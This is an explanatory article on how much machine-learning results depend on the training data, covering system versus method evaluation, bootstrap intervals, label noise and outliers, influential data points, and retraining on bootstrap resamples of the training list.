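# Retraining on Bootstrap Resamples: How Much a Method's Result Depends on Its Training Data

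## Trained systems, training methods and the bootstrap

Retraining on bootstrap resamples measures how much a machine-learning result depends on the particular examples used for training. In supervised learning, a researcher starts with examples labelled with the right answers, such as emails marked as junk or not junk, and a training procedure turns them into a model that can label new cases. The researcher then checks the model on a test set, which is made up of labelled examples kept out of training, and reports the score.

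A different training list from the same source would have produced a different model, and probably a different score. Many training procedures also involve random choices, such as the starting values of a neural network's weights or the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so changing the seed can change the score even when the list stays the same. How much this variation matters depends on what the score is meant to measure.

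### Systems and methods

Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, distinguish between evaluating a system and evaluating a method. A *system* is a trained model that someone will deploy unchanged. Their example is the foundation model, a large general-purpose model that its developers present as finished. Anyone who retrained it on other data would probably treat the result as a new system and evaluate it separately. A *method* is a procedure for producing systems, which someone may later run on a different dataset. Researchers who compare architectures, training procedures or input features are comparing methods, and they don't want their conclusions to depend on one training set.

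Dietterich (1998) drew this distinction earlier under different names, classifiers and learning algorithms, in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, and illustrated it with two products. The first is a medical instrument that sorts blood cells. The manufacturer collects cells, has an expert label them, trains a classifier once and builds it into every instrument, so that classifier's accuracy is what matters. The second is an email program with a junk-mail filter. Users flag junk, and the program periodically relearns its filtering rules from the accumulated messages. The seller has to choose a learning algorithm, because the filters customers will use do not exist yet.

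Products of the second kind are now common. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) list several examples: services that fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task) on each customer's data, organisations that retrain whenever new data arrive, and hospitals that might train a published setup on their own patients' records. They call the released model a checkpoint and describe it as "one sample from a recipe". Their "recipe" includes the training data, so applying the same procedure to new data makes a new recipe, though it is still the same method in the sense used here.

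### Two definitions of performance

Both notions of performance start from a loss, ℓ(f(x), y), which is the cost of predicting f(x) when the right answer is y. In classification the usual choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. System performance is the expected loss of a trained system f on a new example (X, Y) from the source of interest:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate f would have on infinitely many new examples. The system stays fixed and only the examples vary.

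For method performance, write A(D, s) for the system that method A produces from a training list D and a seed s. Then average over both:

Rₙ(A) = E[R(A(D, s))]

The average is over seeds and over training lists of n examples, all drawn from the same source. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) uses essentially the same two definitions. Before training, R(f) is a random quantity because it depends on the training list and seed, whereas Rₙ(A) is a single number once the source and list size are given. The definition includes the list size because a method that does well with 10,000 examples may do badly with 500.

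*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) counts the whole training procedure as part of the method A. This includes searching over settings such as the learning rate and stopping training early when a validation score stops improving, as long as these steps use no data beyond the training list.

Which quantity matters depends on the purpose. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, suggest that a practitioner deploying a specific model cares most about that model's error, while a researcher comparing fitting algorithms may care about the average. Eve and colleagues argue more firmly that trained predictors may be enough for deployment, but that the research literature is about learning algorithms.

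### What one holdout score measures

Dietterich uses the example of a junk-mail filter. In a version with invented numbers, a company trains a filter on 2,000 labelled messages and tests it on 1,000 others, of which it classifies 960 correctly. This 96% accuracy directly estimates how well this particular filter works. It would be the right figure to advertise if the company planned to install the same filter on every customer's computer.

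But the company is shipping the learning algorithm, and each customer's copy will train on 2,000 messages of its own. Suppose that everybody's mail comes from one source, that the first filter's true accuracy is 96%, and that training on four other lists would have produced filters with accuracies of 94%, 89%, 95% and 91%. The average over the five is 93%. The claim "Our algorithm filters mail with 96% accuracy" then overstates the average by three points, even though the test was done correctly, and one customer in five has a filter that misjudges more than a tenth of incoming messages.

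Researchers routinely make this mistake. Luo and Barber give a typical claim about a method, "Logistic regression performs well on this problem", and note that the evidence is often a holdout score for one fitted model. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 edition of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed its rivals, but only 13% of the papers on image classification and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining structures in an image) ran a significance test. The median gap in accuracy was 0.01. The review shows that researchers draw conclusions about methods from scores alone, but it is mainly about test sets that are too small, so it doesn't measure how much the scores would have changed under retraining.

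Reporting only one training run seems at least as common outside academic papers. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues surveyed the documentation pages of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of these pages, 192 gave evaluation numbers, but only three gave results from more than one training run. Two pages stated that the released model was the best of three seeds, so its score is likely to be higher than a fourth run would produce.

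A method is called stable if removing one example from the training list hardly ever changes what its systems predict. Every list then gives much the same system. Luo and Barber show, however, that the two questions become nearly the same only for extremely stable methods, and they add that even fairly simple algorithms often vary too much to qualify.

People can also make the reverse mistake and take a result about a method for a result about one trained system. In cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, scores on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Many people read the average score as the accuracy of the final model, which is trained on all the data. Bates and colleagues prove that for ordinary least-squares regression, under standard assumptions, cross-validation estimates the average error across training lists better than it estimates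 the final model's error.

### The bootstrap on a test set

A holdout score has an uncertainty of its own, because the test set is finite. The ideal check would be to collect many more test sets of the same size and see how the score varies. That is rarely affordable. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces the new test sets with random draws from the existing one. For a test set of n items it goes like this:

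1. Draw n items at random from the test set, with replacement. Some items will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Recompute the metric on the drawn items.
3. Repeat the two steps above many times, keeping every value.
4. Sort the values and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The range between those two percentiles is the 95% percentile interval. To see where the spread comes from, suppose that a system labels five test items and gets only the third wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. If the draw is items 3, 1, 3, 5, 2, the error counts twice and accuracy falls to 60%. If the draw is 1, 4, 4, 2, 5, the error drops out and accuracy is 100%. Over thousands of draws from a realistic test set, the values cluster around the original score, and their spread estimates how much the score would vary from one test set to the next.

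All this takes little computation because the system has to process the test set only once, as Ferrer and Riera point out in the tutorial for their software toolkit, *Confidence intervals for evaluation in machine learning*, on PyPI. The program saves the output for each item, and every later draw picks from the saved outputs. They recommend a few thousand draws. Their demonstration on toy data uses 1,000 and gives an accuracy of 0.855, with an interval from about 0.794 to 0.913.

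The same procedure can also compare two systems. The researcher computes the difference between their scores on each draw. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, chance in the selection of test examples is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The interval can be too narrow when test items are dependent or the sample is small. If a test set of speech recordings contains many clips from each speaker, the clips are not independent, and the remedy is to resample whole speakers instead of single clips. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives a small-sample example in which ten half-hours of television have an average of 9.21 minutes of commercials. The percentile interval is 8.38 to 9.99 minutes, and Hesterberg warns that such intervals are too short with so few observations.

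### What the test-set interval leaves out

For the invented junk-mail filter, with 960 correct out of 1,000, the percentile interval runs from roughly 95% to 97%. The method's average of 93% lies outside it, but the bootstrap has not failed, because every draw scored the same filter. The company trained that filter once, on one list and with one seed, and the four steps don't change the list or the seed.

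Eve and colleagues write this as a split of the variance of a holdout score:

Var(score) = E[Var(score | f)] + Var(R(f))

The first term is evaluation noise, the scatter from testing a given system f on a finite test set. The second is training instability, the variation in true performance among the systems that different lists and seeds produce. Bootstrapping the test set estimates the evaluation noise for the one system the researcher has. More draws make that estimate more precise, and a larger test set reduces the noise itself, but neither changes the training instability.

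In 1998, Dietterich listed four sources of random variation in a comparison of learning algorithms: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrong labels in the test data. To account for the training data and the internal randomness, he argued, a statistical procedure has to run the algorithm several times. McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers by counting the test items that only one of them gets wrong, uses just one training run per algorithm. Dietterich therefore advised using it only where the researcher believes that the variation from training data and internal randomness is small.

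That belief can be badly wrong even when only the seed varies. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a method with itself in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*. They trained one neural network design for labelling words in text 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the seed. They then split the resulting systems at random into two equal groups, treated the groups as different methods, and applied a bootstrap significance test to the test scores of pairs drawn from the two groups. At the usual 5% threshold, a sound way of comparing methods should find a significant difference in at most about 5% of pairs. This test found a significant difference in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task.

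The worst result was on detecting events in news text. A gap of about two points in F1 (a common accuracy measure for such tasks) was typically significant there, but one pair in twenty differed by more than 4.3 points, and the largest gap was nine. Picking the best of 50 runs on a separate development set before testing, as many researchers do, helped only somewhat, because 9% to 29% of comparisons still showed "significant" differences.

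Two systems from the same method can differ in quality, and a significance test may detect that correctly, so Reimers and Gurevych are right not to blame the test. The error comes afterwards, when a researcher attributes the difference to the method. Reimers and Gurevych also never changed their training list, so these figures contain none of the variation that a new list would add.

### The proposal to resample the training list

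Ferrer and colleagues propose extending the bootstrap to the training list and the seed, which it normally holds fixed. The researcher draws a resample of the training list, trains a new system on it with a new seed, and scores that system on bootstrap draws from the test set. The researcher repeats this for further resamples and pools all the scores into one interval. Their main reason is that mislabelled examples and outliers may affect some methods more than others, so changing the training list could alter a comparison between methods. Each resample requires a full training run, so they expect researchers to manage far fewer than the thousands of draws routine on a test set. They think researchers can still treat the training list as fixed if they word their claims to match. The procedure covers only new examples from the same source and, according to the PyPI tutorial, cannot deal with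 a shift to a different domain. Ferrer and colleagues offer the procedure as practical advice, without an experiment to show how well the pooled interval performs.

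## How mislabelled examples and outliers change a method's result

A bad example can lower some methods' scores much more than others', which can change how the methods compare. This gives Ferrer and colleagues more reason to resample the training list. A toy problem with six numbers shows how much the effect can differ between methods.

Suppose class 0 has the training values 1, 2 and 3, and class 1 has 7, 8 and 9. One method assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean, and another uses medians instead. The means and medians are both 2 and 8, so both methods put the boundary at 5 and classify all six values correctly. Adding an outlier of 30 to class 0 raises its mean to 9, while the mean of class 1 stays at 8. The first method's boundary moves to 8.5, with class 0 on the upper side, so it puts 1, 2 and 3 in class 1 and 9 in class 0. Of the original six values, it classifies only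 7 and 8 correctly. The median of class 0 rises only to 2.5, so the second method still classifies all six correctly.

A wrong label affects methods differently from an outlier. If we remove the outlier and mislabel the value 9 as class 0, the class means become 3.75 and 7.5, and the mean rule still gets every point right. A method that copies the label of the nearest training example now gets 9 wrong. The outlier at 30 did not harm this method, because none of the six clean points lies near 30.

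| Method | Correct with an outlier at 30 | Correct with 9 mislabelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearer class mean | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Nearer class median | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Label of the nearest example | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Majority label of the nearest three | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

So a ranking of the mean rule against the nearest-example rule depends on which bad example the list happens to contain.

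### Influence function and breakdown point

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that tolerate bad data, has two standard measures of this sensitivity. The *influence function* gives the effect of a very small amount of contamination at a point x:

IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

Here F is the distribution of the data, T(F) is the estimate computed from it, and δₓ is a distribution with all its mass at x. For the mean, the formula gives x minus the mean, which grows in size without limit as x moves away. For the median, it gives a value of fixed size, positive when x is above the median and negative when x is below it. Adding x to a list of n values moves their mean by (x − mean)/(n + 1), which for the outlier above is (30 − 2)/4 = 7. An outlier at 300 would have moved the mean by 74.5, but either outlier moves the median by only 0.5.

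The *breakdown point* measures how well an estimate resists heavy contamination. It is the smallest share of the values that must be replaced with arbitrary ones before the estimate can go arbitrarily far wrong. Replacing one value is enough for the mean, however long the list, while the median requires replacing about half. But on clean, normally distributed data, the median needs about 57% more examples than the mean to reach the same precision. A robust method can therefore do worse than a non-robust one on clean data, yet do better when the data is contaminated.

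In regression, an example's influence depends on its input value as well as its error. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) show that, for a least-squares line through the origin, an example's influence on the slope is proportional to its input value times its residual, the gap between its observed and fitted outcome. The same error in an outcome can therefore change the slope far more at an extreme input than at one near zero, where it has almost no effect.

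These measures suit outliers better than wrong labels. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) distinguishes the heavy-tailed measurement noise that classical robust statistics mainly addresses from label noise, which turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Neither value is extreme, so the harm must come from how the method treats an example whose label contradicts those of its neighbours.

### How hard a badly wrong example pulls

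Most methods fit a model by minimising the total loss over the training list, and each example influences the fit in proportion to the slope of its own loss. The mean minimises the total squared distance, and the slope of a squared distance grows with the distance, so an outlier has more influence the further away it is. The median minimises the total absolute distance, which also grows without bound but has a constant slope for each example, so moving an outlier further away does not increase its influence.

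In classification, the loss usually depends on the margin, a number that is positive when the model predicts the given label and increases with its confidence in that label. A model that has learned the true pattern will have a strongly negative margin on a mislabelled example. The exponential loss, which the boosting method AdaBoost uses, is very steep at such margins, so the example has a very large effect on training. The slope of the logistic loss, the usual choice for neural classifiers, levels off at a magnitude of 1, but this loss still gives the most weight to the examples the model gets most wrong.

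Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, point out that mislabelled examples often fall in exactly this region. They propose a loss with a ceiling:

L(m) = −log[(eᵐ + a) / (eᵐ + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η)

where m is the margin and η is the share of labels that the researcher assumes to be wrong. With a = 0 it becomes the logistic loss again. For an assumed 20% of wrong labels, a is 0.25 and the loss never exceeds about 1.39. The table gives the size of the pull at four margins.

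| Margin | Exponential loss | Logistic loss | Loss of Wang and colleagues, a = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 148 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

With the capped loss, an example at a margin of −5 has almost no effect, whether it is mislabelled or merely unusual. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the method fails to learn something it needed to learn. Capping also makes the loss harder to optimise. A convex loss (one whose curve never bends downwards) that penalises mistakes has to keep rising as the margin gets worse, so a loss with a ceiling cannot be convex. For linear models, convexity guarantees that the optimiser will not get stuck at a poor solution.

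### Boosting and label noise

AdaBoost can give a mislabelled example a large influence on training. It trains a simple classifier, often a decision tree, and then raises the weights of the examples that the classifier got wrong until together they hold half of the total weight. The next classifier trains on the reweighted examples, and the process repeats. At the end, all the classifiers vote. If one of ten equally weighted examples is mislabelled, and the first classifier gets only that one wrong, its share of the weight rises from 10% to 50% in a single round.

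Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured how wrong labels change a comparison of methods. The main alternative to boosting was bagging, which trains each tree on a different bootstrap resample of the training examples and gives each tree an equal vote. Dietterich used C4.5, a standard tree-growing program, to build up to 100 boosted trees or 200 bagged trees on each of nine datasets, after randomly changing 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to wrong ones. The table shows the number of datasets on which the first method was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

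| Labels changed | Boosting v. bagging | Boosting v. a single tree | Bagging v. a single tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5–0–4 | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 |
| 5% | 1–5–3 | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 |
| 10% | 1–6–2 | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 |
| 20% | 0–6–3 | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 |

Boosting did at least as well as bagging in every comparison on the original labels, but did no better in any comparison when 20% of the labels were changed. Most of this reversal had already happened when only 5% were changed.

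The experiment has some weaknesses. Dietterich picked datasets on which at least one pair of ensemble methods had already differed, and used a significance test he knew found differences too often. Neither choice could easily explain the reversal from 5–0 to 0–6. He also changed the labels before splitting off the test data, so the test labels were noisy too. With two classes and 20% of labels flipped, a method with true error rate e has an expected measured rate of 0.2 + 0.6e, which shrinks the gap between two methods but keeps their order.

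Dietterich also checked the mechanism on one dataset, where 560 of the 2,800 training examples (20%) had wrong labels. AdaBoost soon placed half of its total weight on those examples. For bagging, he offered an untested conjecture that each resample leaves out some of the mislabelled examples, which makes the trees more varied and their vote more useful.

Long and Servedio later proved that randomly flipped labels can make boosting fail completely. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates their 2010 theorem, which applies to every convex potential function, a class of losses that includes those of AdaBoost and the gentler LogitBoost. For each such loss and each noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a learning problem that a linear rule solves perfectly on clean labels, but on which minimising the loss over the flipped labels does no better than a coin toss.

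Four examples with two features each are enough to show how mislabelled examples can change a method's result. All four are positive, and the model classifies an example as positive if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. One example is at (1, 0), one is at (0.01, 0.05), and two are at (0.01, −0.01). The model classifies all four correctly if w₁ is positive and w₂ = 0. It is then trained by minimising the logistic loss with 10% of the labels at each location wrong.

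- The example at (1, 0) has a large first feature, so a large w₁ would make its wrongly labelled copies very costly. This holds w₁ at about 2.3.
- The other three have tiny features and need large weights before their loss falls much. With w₁ held down, the only way to get them is through w₂.
- A positive w₂ helps the example at (0.01, 0.05) five times as much as it hurts either of the two at (0.01, −0.01). The minimum has w₂ at about 18.8.
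- The two examples at (0.01, −0.01) now score 0.01 × (2.3 − 18.8), which is negative. The rule gets two of the four wrong.

The failure in the example above depends on the linear model as well as the convex loss. At each of the three locations 90% of the labels are right, so a model that could fit each location separately would classify everything correctly with the same loss. Many later papers read more into the theorem. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects such readings, including the claim that every method with a convex loss is inherently ill-suited to random label noise, which the example does not support. *Composite Binary Losses* had already suggested that robustness might depend on the combination of loss and algorithm rather than on either alone. Freund's BrownBoost uses a non-convex loss to avoid the problem, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014)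 reports experiments in which this worked.

### Memorising wrong labels, and averaging them away

The nearest-example rule in the toy problem memorises every label in the training list, right or wrong, and extends it to nearby points. Large neural networks have enough parameters to do much the same, but they do it gradually. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which networks learned the clean patterns first and memorised the wrong labels later. If networks generally learn in this order, two researchers who train the same network on the same flawed list can get different results just because one stopped training earlier.

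Averaging reduces memorisation. In the toy problem, a vote among the three nearest examples overrules the wrong label at 9. Bagging does something similar with whole trees. Regularisation, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training list, also reduces the influence of single examples. It can be a penalty on large weights, early stopping, or low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a network and trained while the original weights stay fixed. All of these methods also reduce the influence of good examples, so they may lower accuracy on a clean list.

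*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested three language models on sentiment classification of Yelp reviews, with up to 40% of the training labels flipped. With clean labels, Qwen2-0.5B had the highest accuracy at 94.4%, followed by Llama-2-7B at 94.1% and GPT-2 at 91.3%. With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2 fell from first to last at 57.7%, not far above guessing, while Llama-2 scored 85.1% and GPT-2 scored 75.5%. When 40% of the training reviews contained typing errors instead of flipped labels, all three models stayed within half a percentage point of their clean scores.

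Qwen2, which was trained with adapters, fell the most, although some earlier studies found that adapters limit memorisation. GPT-2, with all its weights retrained, fell less. The models also differ in size and pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapters. The scores are also erratic. On question answering, Llama-2 scored 52.2 with 30% of the answers replaced and 73.9 with 40%. More wrong answers should not raise a score by 20 points, so something else probably varied between those runs, perhaps the seed or the choice of examples to corrupt. Qwen2's 37-point drop is large enough to take seriously, but the exact order of the models at any one noise level is less certain.

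### Random and systematic label errors

Dietterich, Long and Servedio, and the sentiment experiment all used random errors, where every label has the same chance of being wrong. With such errors, the majority label among similar examples is still right as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. In a small simulation, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, on a single pair of responses with some of the preference labels flipped. The model's predicted probability for the better response settled at one minus the flip rate. With 40% of the labels flipped, that probability was 0.6 instead of 1, so the model was less confident but still ranked the pair correctly.

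With limited data and flexible models, random errors can still change how methods rank. Wang and colleagues compared ways of training a language model directly on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best known, applies the logistic loss to pairs of responses. IPO uses the same pairs with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin. The researchers trained Qwen-3-1.7B on an Anthropic dialogue dataset and used GPT-5 to judge how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before preference training.

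| Extra labels flipped | DPO win rate | IPO win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 75.4% | 71.7% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 58.2% | 63.3% |

The data in the first row already contains errors. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real preference data are noisy. The order changed in only one of their four combinations of model and dataset. IPO was ahead throughout in the other three, though by just 0.2 points in one of them before any flipping. IPO's squared loss has no ceiling, so a ceiling can't explain why IPO held up. Its fixed margin is a more likely reason. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps fitting each pair more firmly, including the wrong ones.

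Real labelling errors are often systematic, meaning that some kinds of example are mislabelled more often than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this as typical of preference data, where complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for training classifiers that detect harmful requests. Human annotators disagreed with 27.5% of the original labels they checked. They changed labels from safe to harmful at a rate of 18.7% for adversarial prompts, which disguise their intent, and 7.0% for the rest. Annotators can be wrong too, but the difference suggests that errors are more common among adversarial prompts, where correct labels matter most for a safety classifier.

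More data does not correct a systematic labelling error. If most examples of some type are mislabelled, adding more examples with the same error rate leaves the majority wrong. Methods built to tolerate random errors may even make the result worse. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared DPO with Dr.DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the Anthropic data and flipped preferences either at random or based on length, so that the labels favoured shorter responses. The scores below are the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly, where guessing gives 50.

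| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 51.7 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 |

When labels were flipped at random, Dr.DPO stayed ahead at every flip rate. When they were flipped by length, it led by ten points at a 10% rate, trailed by five at 20%, and ended up worse than guessing. This may be because a robust method discounts pairs that disagree with the pattern it has learned, so when the errors themselves form a pattern, it discounts the correct pairs. Cho and colleagues were promoting a third method, and Wang and colleagues were promoting their own loss, but both reversals are between two existing methods, so bias in the comparison is less of a concern.

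Systematic errors sometimes do less harm than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded comparisons of responses and found that a systematic shift in the ratings did little harm, while random errors lowered performance gradually. A shift that leaves most responses in the same order preserves most of the information a reward model needs. The harm depends on whether the errors point the model towards a wrong rule, which can't be determined from the error rate alone. Studies that flip labels at random, which are the easiest to run, may therefore underestimate the harm done by real errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites one such case, in which the language model BERT performed well despite synthetic label noise but much worse with realistic errors.

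### Conclusions that turn on a few examples

A few examples can decide a result even when nothing is wrong with them. Broderick and colleagues looked for the smallest set of data points whose removal would overturn a published finding in economics. They estimated each point's influence from a single fit, dropped the most influential points, and reran the analysis to confirm the change.

One of their cases is a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. In the original estimate, access to credit lowered household business profits by $4.55 per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88, which is not distinguishable from zero. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 households, fewer than one in a thousand, changed it to a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant. The sign change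 alone is not very surprising for an estimate so close to zero, but a significant result from dropping 15 households is harder to dismiss.

The standard error does not reflect this because it describes random variation, whereas Broderick and colleagues remove the points whose removal changes the estimate most. Their formulas imply that dropping k points can shift an estimate by up to roughly √k standard errors when the influence is concentrated in those points. Removing the single Mexican household shifted the estimate by 4.95, close to the limit of 5.88. The household was clearly an extreme case, and the standard error fell to 3.19 without it.

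Dropping a few points can reverse a result even when the data contain no extreme cases. In simulations with normal data and a correct model, Broderick and colleagues could flip the sign of the estimated effect by dropping under 1% of the points whenever the effect was small compared with the noise. A bigger sample shrinks the standard error but does not remove the problem, because the shift from dropping the 1% of points that most affect the estimate settles at a fixed size. However, some of the published results they examined held up when they dropped 5% or even 10% of the data.

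Rankings of AI models can be just as sensitive to a few data points. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into a strength score for each. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. They used an approximation to find those votes, then confirmed the change by recomputing the scores without them. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust.

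Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The finding mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied, which a list of ranks does not show. Many comparisons of training methods, such as those in the medical imaging papers, are also close. A few training examples could plausibly decide some of those comparisons, but neither Broderick and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues retrained a neural network to test this.

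A further difficulty with neural networks is that an example's effect depends on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network on images of handwritten digits. The training data included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, along with 500 bad examples, which were images of 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7. The trained network classified 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without a patch, the figure rose to 60.5%, although most people would expect the added images to dilute the bad ones.

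In the shorter list, every digit from 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label 7, so the network could attribute the label to the shape of the digit. With the clean images in the longer list, only the patch could explain the label. The 500 bad examples were the same in both lists, but testing them only in the shorter one would have made them look nearly harmless.

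## Resampling the training list and retraining

Resampling a training list, like resampling a test set, uses random draws from the list in place of new examples from the source. Hesterberg calls this the plug-in principle, because it substitutes an estimate (here, the list) for something unknown (the source).

### The procedure

With a step for hyperparameters added (settings such as the learning rate, which training does not adjust by itself), the procedure of Ferrer and colleagues goes like this for a training list of n examples:

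1. Set aside a test set, and never draw training examples from it.
2. Draw n examples at random from the training list, with replacement.
3. Pick a new seed.
4. Either repeat the hyperparameter search using only this resample, or keep the values from an earlier search.
5. Train a new system on the resample.
6. Score the system on the test set and save its output for every item.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 as often as the budget allows, and keep every score.

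In step 4, the researcher can either repeat the hyperparameter search on each resample or keep the hyperparameters fixed. Repeating the search is closer to what a new user of the method would do, and it includes the variation that the search itself adds. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran three common search methods 20 times each, with up to 200 trials per search and everything else fixed. On average, the searches caused about as much variance in the final score as random initial weights did. But at 200 trials per search, 20 resamples would need about 4,000 training runs instead of 20. A researcher who keeps the hyperparameters fixed avoids nearly all of those runs, and should say that the result holds for those settings.

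If the researcher repeats the search for settings on each resample, different resamples may get different settings, so the scores do not describe any single configuration. Ferrer and colleagues accept this in nested cross-validation, which tunes separately inside each fold, because the aim is to compare methods and each method includes its own search.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, give a worked case with fixed settings. For each of nine chemistry datasets, they trained a small neural network on ten resamples of the training list, scored all ten systems on the same test set, and compared them in pairs. Five of the datasets show the range of results:

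| Dataset | Training examples | Mean accuracy | Average accuracy gap between two runs | Test predictions that differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CYP2D6-Sub | 427 | 75.2% | 4.2 points | 13.3% |
| BACE | 968 | 77.9% | 1.8 points | 16.1% |
| MOF-thermal | 1,251 | 71.8% | 1.5 points | 21.8% |
| BBB-Martins | 1,300 | 86.7% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| AMES | 4,658 | 77.9% | 1.6 points | 15.2% |

The accuracy gaps are much smaller than the shares of changed predictions because most of the changes cancel out. BACE has 242 test molecules, and two runs typically disagree on about 39 of them. One run is right on roughly 22 of those and the other on roughly 17, so their accuracies differ by only four or five molecules. A chemist who uses the predictions to decide which molecules to synthesise would still get noticeably different lists from the two runs. So an interval for accuracy can be narrow even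 though many individual predictions depend on the resample. Each run had its own seed, so the figures include some seed variance.

### How much of the list a resample contains

One random draw misses a particular example with probability 1 − 1/n. The n draws are independent, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, and the example appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

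If we draw n times with replacement from a list of n examples, the resample contains on average 65.1% of the examples when n is 10, 63.4% when n is 100 and 63.2% when n is 2,000. As n grows, this share approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. In a long list, on average about 37% of the examples are missing from a given resample, another 37% appear once, 18% appear twice and 8% appear three times or more.

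A resample of 2,000 messages therefore contains about 1,264 different messages, with a standard deviation of about 14 across resamples. This variation seems to matter very little. Peng (2025), in *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation*, compared the ordinary bootstrap with a version that keeps drawing until it has exactly 63.2% of the examples. Over 100 seeds and twelve datasets, only 6 of 57 comparisons of average results differed at the 5% level, and about three would be expected by chance alone.

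The missing 37% matters more, because a system trained on 1,264 different messages, some of them repeated, will usually do worse than one trained on all 2,000. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) gives this as a reason to train every network in an ensemble on the full list. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) measured the loss of accuracy in simulations based on eight datasets. In all eight, ensembles whose members each trained on a resample had errors between 3% and 38% larger than ensembles trained on the full list. These figures are for averages over several networks, which probably hide some of the loss in each network.

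The average score over resamples is a poor estimate of what the method achieves with n examples. A run on the full list gives a better estimate, and the resamples can be used to estimate the spread. That spread may be somewhat too wide, because systems trained on fewer different examples tend to vary more.

The loss can also bias a comparison between methods. A method whose accuracy has stopped improving by 1,264 examples loses almost no accuracy, while one that is still improving quickly at that point loses more. If the second method is slightly ahead on the full list, it may fall behind on most of the resamples because it needs more data.

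### Copies in the training and validation parts

Repeated examples cause trouble when the training procedure splits its list again, for instance to tune hyperparameters or decide when to stop. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) warns that duplicates call for extra care in such nested schemes. Suppose the procedure randomly puts 80% of a resample into a training part and 20% into a validation part. The chance that a given validation example has no copy in the training part is (1 − 1/n)^(0.8n), or about 45%, so the system has already trained on about 55% of the validation examples.

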